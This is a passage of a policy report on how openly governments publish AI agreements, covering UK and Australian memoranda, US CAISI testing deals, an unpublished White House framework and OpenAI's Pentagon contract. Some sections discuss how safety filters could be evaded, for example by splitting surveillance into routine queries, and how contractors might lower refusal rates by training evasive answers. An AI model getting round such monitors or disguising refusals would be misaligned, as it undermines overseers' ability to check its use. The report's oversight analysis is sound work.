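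Anthropic's memorandum has the opposite problem because it came before the purchase. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will first help people find work and training. The memorandum stated the general aim of improving online services, but it could not include the price, the model or who would hold the information jobseekers entered.

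The Google DeepMind memorandum requires a separate data-sharing agreement before either side processes any personal data. This is a sensible safeguard, but it puts the terms that people would most want to read in another document, which the memorandum does not commit either side to publishing.

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a second memorandum with the company, a research agreement that provides for shared data, joint publications and work on two initial topics. These are how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goals, and how AI affects the economy. The announcement summarizes the agreement but does not reproduce it, so even in Britain the public has less access to the more technical of the two documents.

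### British contract notices and the national-security exemption

When a department buys something, procurement law should create a separate public record. The Procurement Act 2023 covers most British public purchasing that began on or after 24 February 2025, apart from purchases by devolved Scottish bodies. For a typical large contract, the department posts notices on the government website Find a Tender when it invites bids, when it chooses a supplier and after it signs. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, the department must generally publish a copy within 90 days of signing. US agencies have no equivalent general duty to publish their contracts.

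The department may redact the copy to protect national security. It may also remove commercially sensitive information if there is an overriding public interest in keeping it secret.

A broader exemption lets a department decide that, in the interests of national security, the Act should not apply to a contract at all. The Act then doesn't require the department to publish any notices or a copy of the contract. An exempt contract may therefore leave no public record, whereas a redacted one shows that a deal exists and often what subjects it covers, as the heading "System Oversight" did in OpenAI's Pentagon amendment.

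In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud service. The announcement, like a Pentagon award notice, gave the supplier, value and general purpose, but little indication of what limits apply to any AI that the armed forces run on the service. The contract is far above the £5 million threshold for publishing a copy, but the duty to publish applies only if the ministry began the purchase under the new Act and did not exempt it. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind, published three months later, mentions neither the contract nor defence.

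### Access for US testers

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed the US government's first testing agreements in August 2024, in memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not include the text of the memoranda. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding.

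The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. It did not say what had changed, so even someone who had obtained the 2024 memoranda could not assume they were current.

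| Term | 2024 agreements | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Major new models", not defined | Models before and after release, not listed |
| How early | Before release, with no number of days | Same |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Who may take part | The US institute, with British help on feedback to the companies | Experts from across the US government |
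| Where testing happens | Not mentioned | Classified settings are allowed |
| Who may publish results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The line on safeguards is the most informative. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to see what it does when it does not refuse. Testing the ordinary version mostly measures how well the refusals work. But "frequently" describes what companies have done, so a reader cannot tell whether the agreements require this access or whether a company could withhold it for a particularly sensitive model.

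By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name the models. This can be justified, since a company may not want competitors to know that an unreleased model exists.

That same month, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed a section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The short announcement's wording is still on NIST's own site and in a NIST email bulletin.

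### Who decides whether to publish test results

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of such an order (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

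Publication of assessments has not stopped entirely. NIST's publication list includes entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. Z.ai published the weights of both, so the centre could download and test them without an agreement. These assessments therefore show nothing about how the access agreements work.

Members of Congress also found the later assessments less complete. Representative Ro Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

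A clause on publication would be worth seeing because it would show who can withhold a report. If the agreements let a company block publication, the public should discount the absence of bad news about its models. If they leave the decision to the government, the administration is responsible for any report that goes unpublished.

### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a second set of testing arrangements, a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the framework, companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

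Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it was supposed to cover:

- confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk during government access
- protection of the company's intellectual property
- limits on how the government may use the model and what it may disclose
- the "trusted partners" that would also get early access

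Much the same terms are missing from the announcements of the CAISI agreements. The order classifies the test of a model's cyber abilities and the threshold at which a model is covered. There is a reasonable case for that, since adversaries would learn from a published threshold what the government considers dangerous. But the order does not classify the framework as a whole. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which expresses a preference rather than a security reason.

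The White House did not publish its AI model evaluation framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms attended a meeting about it on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. Some small developers may therefore not have read rules that larger rivals helped write.

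Companies may also face more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. The government had lifted its June export restrictions on two Anthropic models only after the company strengthened their security, and OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Companies that saw this would have good reason to join even if the framework is not legally binding.

A group of U.S. senators asked for a public framework set out in statute in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They also requested an unclassified answer within 30 days about the administration's current approach, with a classified annex if necessary. The same division would work for the framework, with officials keeping the thresholds in a classified annex and publishing the rest.

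Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under FOIA. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered this and other legal challenges to the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Within days the government had produced 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by the speed but thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

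### What is known of AISI's access

AISI's published terms are hardly more detailed than CAISI's. None of the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives a number of days, a list of models or a rule on safeguards, or states whether a company may see or change AISI's findings before publication.

Accounts of particular tests have disclosed more. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports describe testing the models' abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development for a limited period before release. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the two institutes versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could look for ways around its safeguards.

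Companies also mention outside testing in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These sources are good evidence that testers had a certain kind of access on a certain occasion, but weak evidence of what the agreement required, because a company may have offered more or less than it had to. Readers also see only the tests that someone chose to describe, and a system card would not show that a company had refused to give AISI a model.

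### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Australia followed the British practice. Its memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, is public in full and is "not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute but not for access to unreleased models. It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulation.

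Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres, a firmer commitment than most of those in the British texts. The memorandum and the expectations are both public, so a local journalist could compare the company's conduct with them. The parties may also make separate arrangements on particular subjects, which the memorandum does not require them to publish.

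### Full texts and binding terms

| Agreement | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| British memoranda, 2025 | Published in full | Not binding |
| Australia and Anthropic, 2026 | Published in full | Not binding |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Published in full | Voluntary |
| US testing memoranda, 2024 | Announced, not published | Not binding, according to Jackson |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Announced, not published | Not stated |
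| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Some records released through FOIA | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's classified Pentagon deal, 2026 | Eight sentences published, more through FOIA | Binding contract |

Whether governments publish an agreement seems to depend more on whether it was meant to be seen than on whether it is binding. At least some of the US testing arrangements are voluntary but still secret. The British memoranda announced partnerships that ministers wanted to advertise, while the testing terms were written for the people doing the tests.

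The White House accord supports this explanation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump posted the two-page text and its signatures on social media on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The administration publicized this accord while keeping the more technical framework private.

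A published text can still become more useful after it is signed, because people can ask what happened next. The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published some in December, including a deadline of 31 December for each company to hire its auditor. Anyone can check in January whether the companies have done so. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and under the accord they report to the company's board.

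Readers can learn more about how a government may use a model from a few binding sentences than from a complete memorandum. Critics of OpenAI's Pentagon deal could argue over "intentionally" because the word might decide whether the Pentagon had broken its contract, but there is little reason to examine "explore" as closely in a nonbinding memorandum. The British memoranda are more useful for showing which subjects a company and a ministry have been discussing. A member of parliament can use them to ask about defence work with Cohere, for example, before there is a contract that could be redacted.

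## What could outsiders check if the terms were published?

If agencies published their AI contracts in full, outsiders could check companies' and officials' statements about a deal against the signed terms. They still could not tell whether the parties were following those terms. That would take evidence of how the system runs and how people use it, such as test results, logs or an auditor's findings.

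For each part of an agreement, the table lists one public claim that the full text would help to test. Most of the examples come from OpenAI because it has made the most specific claims.

| Part | Claim to test | Who could test it | Further evidence needed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and dates | The developer itself supplies the agency | Journalists, rival suppliers | Contracts held by resellers and defence contractors | True of the direct Pentagon deals, unclear for Maven |
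| Ceiling and obligated amount | Each 2025 award is a $200 million deal | Journalists, congressional staff | Payments under other award numbers | Misleading: $2.0 million on record for OpenAI in March 2026 |
| Work statement | The military uses Claude for analysis, planning and cyber operations | Researchers, journalists | Task orders and records of use | 2025 tasks partly public, later ones blacked out |
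| Usage restrictions | OpenAI's contract contains its three red lines | Lawyers, legislators, employees | Government legal opinions on what is "lawful" | Quoted clauses are narrower on weapons and automated decisions |
| Model-access terms | OpenAI never agreed to "minimal refusal rates" | Journalists, researchers | Tests of the version supplied | Unsettled, signed text not released |
| Company staff inside the agency | Cleared OpenAI safety researchers are "in the loop" | Employees, the Pentagon's inspector general | Staff numbers, duties and any power to stop a use | Engineers' support role confirmed, safety role not |
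| Oversight and audit rights | OpenAI can "independently verify" its red lines | Cleared employees, congressional committees | Logs of blocked and overridden requests | Unsettled, section blacked out |
| Data rights | Suppliers do not train public models on government data | Rival suppliers, privacy researchers | An audit of where the data goes | Civilian rules require such a term, nothing public for classified networks |
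| Termination | OpenAI can leave if the government breaks the terms | Lawyers, investors | Whether the government could compel supply | Untested |
| Modifications | OpenAI's March wording on surveillance is still in force | Journalists, FOIA requesters | Every amendment signed since | Unsettled, no signed copy known to be public |

Money is the easiest part to check, because spending databases already cover much of it. Some other claims can be tested only by comparing contracts. For example, OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. According to the leaked account of Google's deal, Google must adjust its safety filters on request and has no veto over lawful operations. If that account is right, either Google got different terms or OpenAI's unpublished sections contain something similar. Anyone with both contracts could find out which. Rival suppliers would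 be good at this, since each knows its own terms and has a commercial reason to notice if a competitor got better ones.

Termination rights are hard to check from published terms because even a clear clause might fail when a company most needed it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report from early 2026 that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

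### The refusal-rate dispute

The Pentagon released a contract text that promised OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but both sides deny that the phrase is in their final agreement. The signed version of modification P00003 would show what they agreed on 6 February 2026. To see what they have agreed since, outsiders would also need the full text of the 27 February amendment, because the Pentagon blacked out its passage on these models.

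Neither document would show how often the deployed model refuses. OpenAI could train a very compliant model without any clause requiring it, and a model supplied under the disputed clause might still refuse fairly often.

Only tests can answer that question, and two published ones got very different results. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 public models on military questions, including some about when troops may use force and how they should treat detainees. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined nine questions, or 1.7 per cent, which implies a test of about 530 questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and the highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 per cent.

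The two tests covered different sets of models, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. But a figure such as "the model refuses two per cent of requests" means little unless readers know which test produced it. The veterans' test also counted "soft deflections" separately from outright refusals, and these ranged from zero to 21.3 per cent. A contractor could lower a model's refusal rate by training it to give evasive answers.

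An average can also hide the cases that matter most. In *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to occur in high-consequence situations, such as questions about whom soldiers were authorized to engage. The paper treats those refusals as failures because they leave the user without help, but someone worried about domestic surveillance would want the model to refuse certain requests every time. A useful test report would therefore give separate results for lawful military tasks and for uses the contract forbids. It would also identify the exact model version and record whether OpenAI's separate filters were running, because a test of the model alone would not show what the filters block.

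The Pentagon may already have some of this evidence. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the department can test the company's models before deploying them. It is less clear whether officials take full advantage of such opportunities. After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models, and did not get a full answer.

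Heidy Khlaaf, whose comments the AI Now Institute republished, argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these awards. She also noted that the department had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects may not need such tests, and the 2025 awards were for prototypes. That reason for skipping them became much weaker once the Pentagon put the models on classified networks for real work.

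### OpenAI's control of its safety stack

Whether OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack is mainly a question about the contract. The answer is probably in the "System Oversight" section, which the Pentagon blacked out. A readable copy might show:

- who may read users' prompts and the model's answers
- whether OpenAI needs approval to change a filter
- who decides, and how quickly, when a filter blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful
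- whether either side must report a suspected breach, and to whom

If neither this section nor any other clause gave OpenAI control of its filters, the company's discretion would depend on the Pentagon's continued tolerance.

OpenAI's other claim, that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, is partly technical. A classifier can examine a request and any data that comes with it. But if an analyst asks the model to find patterns in a million phone location records, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the phones belong to Americans, where the agency got the records or why it wants the answer. OpenAI could probably detect a request to rank citizens by loyalty much more easily than a surveillance programme split into thousands of routine queries.

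To test the claim, outsiders would need to know how many requests the filters flagged, how many they blocked and how many of those blocks someone overrode. A count of violations would be useful, but a count of zero could mean either that nobody misused the system or that the filters missed the misuse. The count would be easier to interpret if testers also submitted forbidden requests on purpose and reported how many the filters caught.

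The promise to deploy only through the cloud is easier to check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement restricts the models to "cloud networks". The published clause would show which deployments OpenAI has allowed, and an inspector could compare it with a list of the systems that run the models.

OpenAI's cleared employees are in the best position to make these checks, but secrecy rules limit what they can tell the public, and they work for one of the parties. A congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would be more independent. Neither appears to have published a review of the arrangement.

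### How government lawyers read "lawful"

Even if the Pentagon published the full text of a contract for "all lawful purposes," readers might not know what it allows, because government lawyers may have written their interpretation in a memo that nobody outside the executive branch has read.

This has happened before. Laperruque recalls legal memos from 2001 in which the Justice Department claimed that the government could lawfully use torture and carry out dragnet surveillance of Americans. The executive branch treated the memos as law until officials withdrew them as unsound. Members of Congress have also asked for years how the government's purchases of Americans' personal data from brokers comply with the Fourth Amendment, but the executive branch has never published its reasoning.

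The same problem affects ordinary words such as "surveillance", which the government reads narrowly. Laperruque could not tell, for example, whether OpenAI's March wording would stop the military from using bought data to build profiles of people who had visited certain websites.

The most useful addition would be an unclassified summary of how the Pentagon interprets the main limits, with a few worked examples. One could show whether an analyst may use the model to search purchased data for a named American. The Pentagon could also promise to tell Congress and the supplier when its interpretation changes. Tillipman suggests that the contract also require staff to follow set procedures when information about Americans turns up incidentally. An auditor could then check compliance without first having to determine what anyone had intended.

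### What users do on classified networks

Anthropic has said that the Pentagon and other national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A published statement of work could confirm that the parties planned these uses, but not which operations involved Claude. The public learned from news reports that the Pentagon had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

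Users' accounts can help a little. The Pentagon's AI office presented its July 2025 awards as a way to develop agentic AI. Fourteen months later, an unnamed official told Vincent that staff on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, could not build agents or connect the models to other software. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. One anonymous user's account of one platform is weak evidence about a whole programme, but no award notice would have revealed the gap. Most users of classified networks are less free to speak.

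An agency can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Laperruque gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators reportedly spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. One operator described adding only "a stamp of approval". Reviews like these might comply with a US contract that required a person to approve each strike. To judge whether the approval was meaningful, an auditor would need to know how long reviewers took and how often they rejected the model's suggestion.

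A periodic audit summary could cover much of this without describing any operation. It could give the number of users, the broad types of task, the breaches auditors found and how they looked for them. Its value would depend on the auditor having access to the logs, access that Anthropic, for one, did not have.

Overseers need a standard to measure conduct against, and until Congress writes one, these contracts contain some of the few specific limits available. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* argues, probably correctly, that no contract was ever going to stop the government from misusing AI, and that only congressional oversight and legislation will.

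### Intermediaries and side agreements

Users of Palantir's Maven system have moved from Claude to other models, apparently including ChatGPT, and it is not clear which contract covers that use. The eight published sentences should apply if OpenAI supplies Maven under its own Pentagon agreement, but may not if Palantir buys access separately.

Agencies could narrow this gap by requiring a contractor to list each outside model in its product and the usage restrictions that come with it. Publishing that list and the "flow-down" clauses, which are terms a main contractor must pass to its own suppliers, would show whether a developer's ban still applies to the product's users. It would not require Palantir to reveal what it pays.

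Parties can also put important terms in an annex or a separate letter. Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal that Google and Amazon made with Israel in 2021, shows how far private terms can differ from public ones. According to leaked documents described by The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to warn Israel secretly when another country made them hand over Israeli data, by sending Israel's Finance Ministry a payment whose amount contained a code for that country. Android Authority reports that the contract also set aside some of the companies' normal terms of service, though both companies told the publication they had done nothing illegal. Customers and journalists who relied on the published terms would have misunderstood what Israel had bought. Nimbus is a cloud contract with a foreign government, however, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon's AI deals contain similar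 terms.

OpenAI has described its exclusion of the intelligence agencies but not quoted it, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Pentagon's promise could be in a letter or an email, or an official might have made it only in a meeting. The exclusion may also not be meant to last. In March, The Intercept (2026) quoted OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan as writing that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

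The simplest remedy is a signed statement that the published text is the whole agreement, along with a list of every annex, letter and company policy that forms part of it. The parties could keep the contents of a classified annex secret and still list its title, date and length, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

### Amendments after publication

Anyone who obtained P00003 in mid-February 2026 would have had a superseded document by the end of the month, and the surveillance terms changed again a few days later.

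A disclosure can come too late to inform the decision it was meant for. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed over the White House framework for testing AI models, measured the records' value in "weeks". The group had requested them on 7 August, and Congress had to decide as early as 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said one of its programmes needed. Meanwhile, new models were going through the secret review.

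Publishing each modification promptly would solve most of this problem. Ideally the agency would mark the changes against the previous version, so readers could see at once if "shall not" had become "should not". Even a heavily redacted modification would be useful. If an agency numbers its modifications consecutively and publishes P00003 and P00005, readers can tell that P00004 is missing and ask about it.

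The parties may also change how they apply a clause without amending it. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. If such a group agreed on what counts as "deliberate" monitoring, its minutes could be as important as a new clause for understanding what the contract allows.

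### How informative are disclosures that companies write?

Companies would write some of these additional disclosures themselves, and a study of AI sales to US state and local governments gives reason to expect little from such disclosures. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their products to public agencies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, created the form and keeps a public register of completed copies. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance.

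The researchers collected 39 FactSheets, some public and some with restricted access, that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant disclosure, and 3 meant substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, totaling about 20 hours, and attended the coalition's meetings for months.

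Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for that. They disclosed much less about how they had built and tested them:

- On training data, 22 scored 1 and another ten scored 2. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".
- On performance, 21 reported no results at all. Of these, 18 mentioned some measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure.
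- None of the tests that vendors did report used a publicly available dataset, so nobody else could repeat them.
- On governance, most got the lowest score. Many left the answer blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

Some vendors answered a question about performance with a marketing claim, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure does not show how often the reports are wrong.

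The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors often treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition's register works like a marketplace. They also assumed anything they told a government could reach competitors through a records request. "Everything's FOIAed," one said. Another refused to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data it was trained on.

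Several agencies hoped to use the FactSheet to judge quality and risk, while one official wanted to know only how a product would solve the problem. Agencies and vendors both found it useful for starting a conversation. One agency employee thought a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use FactSheets to prepare follow-up questions, and rely on independent audits, pilots and their own tests to assess a product. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone.

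All the vendors in the study had volunteered for a disclosure scheme, so other vendors would probably disclose no more than they did, but there is no way to confirm that from this study. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through existing contacts and worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders, though their findings about its form were unflattering. The scale was not designed for this questionnaire, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. They scored how much vendors disclosed and did not check whether it was true.

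### How far the finding applies to defence contracts

The finding applies best to what frontier developers publish voluntarily about their government work, because they have similar incentives and are also writing for both customers and competitors. Their disclosures seem to follow the same pattern. Anthropic listed what the military used Claude for, and OpenAI described its safeguards in general terms, but neither gave figures for how well its limits worked in practice.

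The study applies less well to what the Pentagon learns in private. The vendors in the interviews were small, with at most 200 employees, and several did not build their own models. OpenAI and Google know how they trained theirs, so they could not give the same excuse. The Pentagon can also demand documents as a condition of payment and classify them to protect them. The companies should then worry less about competitors, and they may tell officials far more than city governments could get from their vendors. The study cannot show whether they do.

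A company can fill in a FactSheet however it likes, but the other party has to agree to a contract's terms, and breaking them may have legal consequences. The study therefore doesn't suggest that published contracts would be uninformative, though it does suggest preferring the signed text to a company's summary of it, and an independent auditor's count of violations to the company's own.

The form of the question probably matters too. All 23 FactSheet questions were open-ended, so vendors could choose what to emphasize. They would have less room to promote their products if they had to state how many requests the filters blocked in a given quarter and how many of those blocks someone overrode. Kuehnert and colleagues did not test that idea, but they suggest studying whether mandatory or more specific rules get better answers, and they mention a New York City law that prescribes how companies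 must measure bias in hiring software.

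## Which terms could be published safely, and what rules would require it?

Agencies could safely publish most of the general terms in their AI contracts, including limits on use, if they removed the details of particular missions, networks and filters. None of the main proposals before Congress in late 2026 would clearly require them to publish those terms.

### The case for secrecy

The Pentagon cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out parts of the 2025 contracts. No official or company appears to have publicly defended those redactions at length, so outsiders must infer much of the reasoning from how the government and the companies treat similar records.

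The military argument for secrecy is that an enemy can learn a lot from small details, which is also why the Pentagon delays publishing its spending entries. In a 1985 case about the CIA, the Supreme Court accepted that seemingly harmless facts can be revealing when combined. A work statement might reveal that a command was preparing for operations in a particular region, and a limit on use might reveal what an American system will not do. For a similar reason, the Pentagon keeps secret parts of its rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force.

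*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center report that favors far more disclosure, concedes that some information may be too sensitive to release, such as anything that would expose intelligence sources and methods.

Companies worry more about competitors, as OpenAI did when it declined to give a reporter estimates of future prices. According to Toh and Ayoub, companies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to keep police and intelligence agencies from disclosing how they use the companies' products. A company might also decide that government work is not worth the public attention, which would leave the armed forces with fewer suppliers.

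### Missions, networks and filters

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details of a particular operation or system. If a work statement names a mission, a target country or a military unit, the Pentagon has good reason to redact those details. It has less reason to redact the type of work, since it has already announced "warfighting" prototypes and the classification levels of the networks that will run the models.

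Technical safeguards could also be partly disclosed. Publishing the patterns a filter looks for could help a spy using a stolen account, or an analyst breaking the rules, word a request to get past it. Publishing who may change the filter, or who decides when it blocks a lawful request, would not help either of them. Publishing the names and postings of company staff could put them at risk, but publishing their number and their power to stop a use would not.

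### Prices and data rights

It is hard to argue that contract totals are trade secrets when the Pentagon publishes ceilings and obligated amounts. GSA also publishes what civilian agencies pay for products from the same developers. A unit price for a specially trained military model is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to undercut the company in the next competition. Agencies could redact unit prices and leave other terms readable, as Anthropic did in the contracts it filed for its share offering.

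The Pentagon has already shown suppliers much of its general approach to data rights. In August 2025 it published a guide to the intellectual property it should seek when it buys AI. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* analyses the guide for companies' lawyers. Publishing a standard clause on who owns the Pentagon's inputs would probably reveal little more. But a list of the model components that a company had agreed to let the Pentagon modify could be a trade secret.

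### Would publicity drive suppliers away?

The best evidence that disclosure might drive suppliers away is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work, and Google finished its contract but did not seek another. However, Trope notes that the contract is not public. News of the work was enough to start the protest, so the Pentagon lost its supplier even though the terms were secret.

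Other companies still wanted defence work. In 2019 the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, said its latest request for AI proposals had drawn 60 applicants. Google itself later won other defence work, and in 2026 it signed its classified deal two months after critics had criticised OpenAI's published clauses in detail. If every supplier had to publish its terms, none could avoid scrutiny by keeping them secret.

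For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles. Firms preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that were awarded quickly. A disclosure rule that delayed awards could therefore put some of them off. Publishing the terms a few weeks after signing would avoid most of this problem.

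### Limits on use

Usage restrictions are the hardest terms to publish safely. Suppose a contract said that a drone's software could not choose a new target after losing contact with its operator. An enemy who read that clause would know that jamming the connection might stop an attack, so the Pentagon would be right to withhold the clause.

The most disputed limits are much more general. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has been public since 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A foreign army would learn little from a contract that repeated it. OpenAI published its clauses on weapons and surveillance in February and March 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have claimed that this harmed any operation.

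The Pentagon also weakens the argument by saying publicly that its suppliers must accept any lawful use. If the contracts set no other limits, the only limits are those in the law, most of which an enemy can already read. If the contracts do set other limits, the Pentagon has given the public a misleading picture of them.

Limits on domestic surveillance are even easier to publish safely, because they protect people in the United States. A foreign agent in the country might benefit from knowing them, but public statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already describe much stronger constraints on the government.

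Congress has dealt with almost the same problem for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires a review of some of these weapons, which officials can waive when there is an "urgent military need". The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. Other details can go in a classified annex. An unclassified notice is not necessarily public, but Congress evidently thought the Pentagon could explain an exception for a specific weapon without revealing secrets, and explaining a general contract clause should be easier.

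These comparisons have limits. OpenAI chose which sentences to publish and may have left out the sensitive ones. The Pentagon may also want secrecy for a reason it would rather not state publicly, which is that a supplier who can read a rival's better terms will ask for the same. That would weaken the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it isn't a security risk.

| Part | What an agency could publish | What it might need to withhold |
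|---|---|---|
| Parties and dates | Legal entities, offices, start and end | Deals whose existence is properly classified |
| Ceiling and obligated amount | Both totals, with updates | Unit prices and unusual discounts |
| Work statement | Types of task and deliverable | Named missions, places and units |
| Usage restrictions | General bans, definitions and exceptions | Limits that expose how a specific weapon behaves |
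| Model-access terms | Model families, network levels, who controls the settings | Network designs, filter rules, unreleased models |
| Company staff inside the agency | Numbers, duties and any power to stop a use | Names and exact postings |
| Oversight and audit rights | Who may inspect what, and who hears about breaches | Details of monitoring that would help someone avoid it |
| Data rights | Ownership and rules on training | Descriptions of sensitive datasets and model components |
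| Termination | Notice periods and grounds for leaving | Plans for keeping a military system running |
| Modifications | Number, date, and the changes to any public term | The same details as in the original |

### The proposals compared

The table shows the situation as of autumn 2026. Several proposals would inform Congress or set rules for the armed forces without making a company's contract terms public.

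| Proposal | Status | What the public would see | Who would enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices under earlier defence acts | In force | Nothing automatically | Defence committees | Company contracts |
| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Approved in committee | Limits on use, in statute | The Pentagon, with Congress overseeing it | Terms on filters, staff and audits |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Passed by the House | A revised directive, if the Pentagon publishes it | The Pentagon, with Congress overseeing it | Limits particular to each company |
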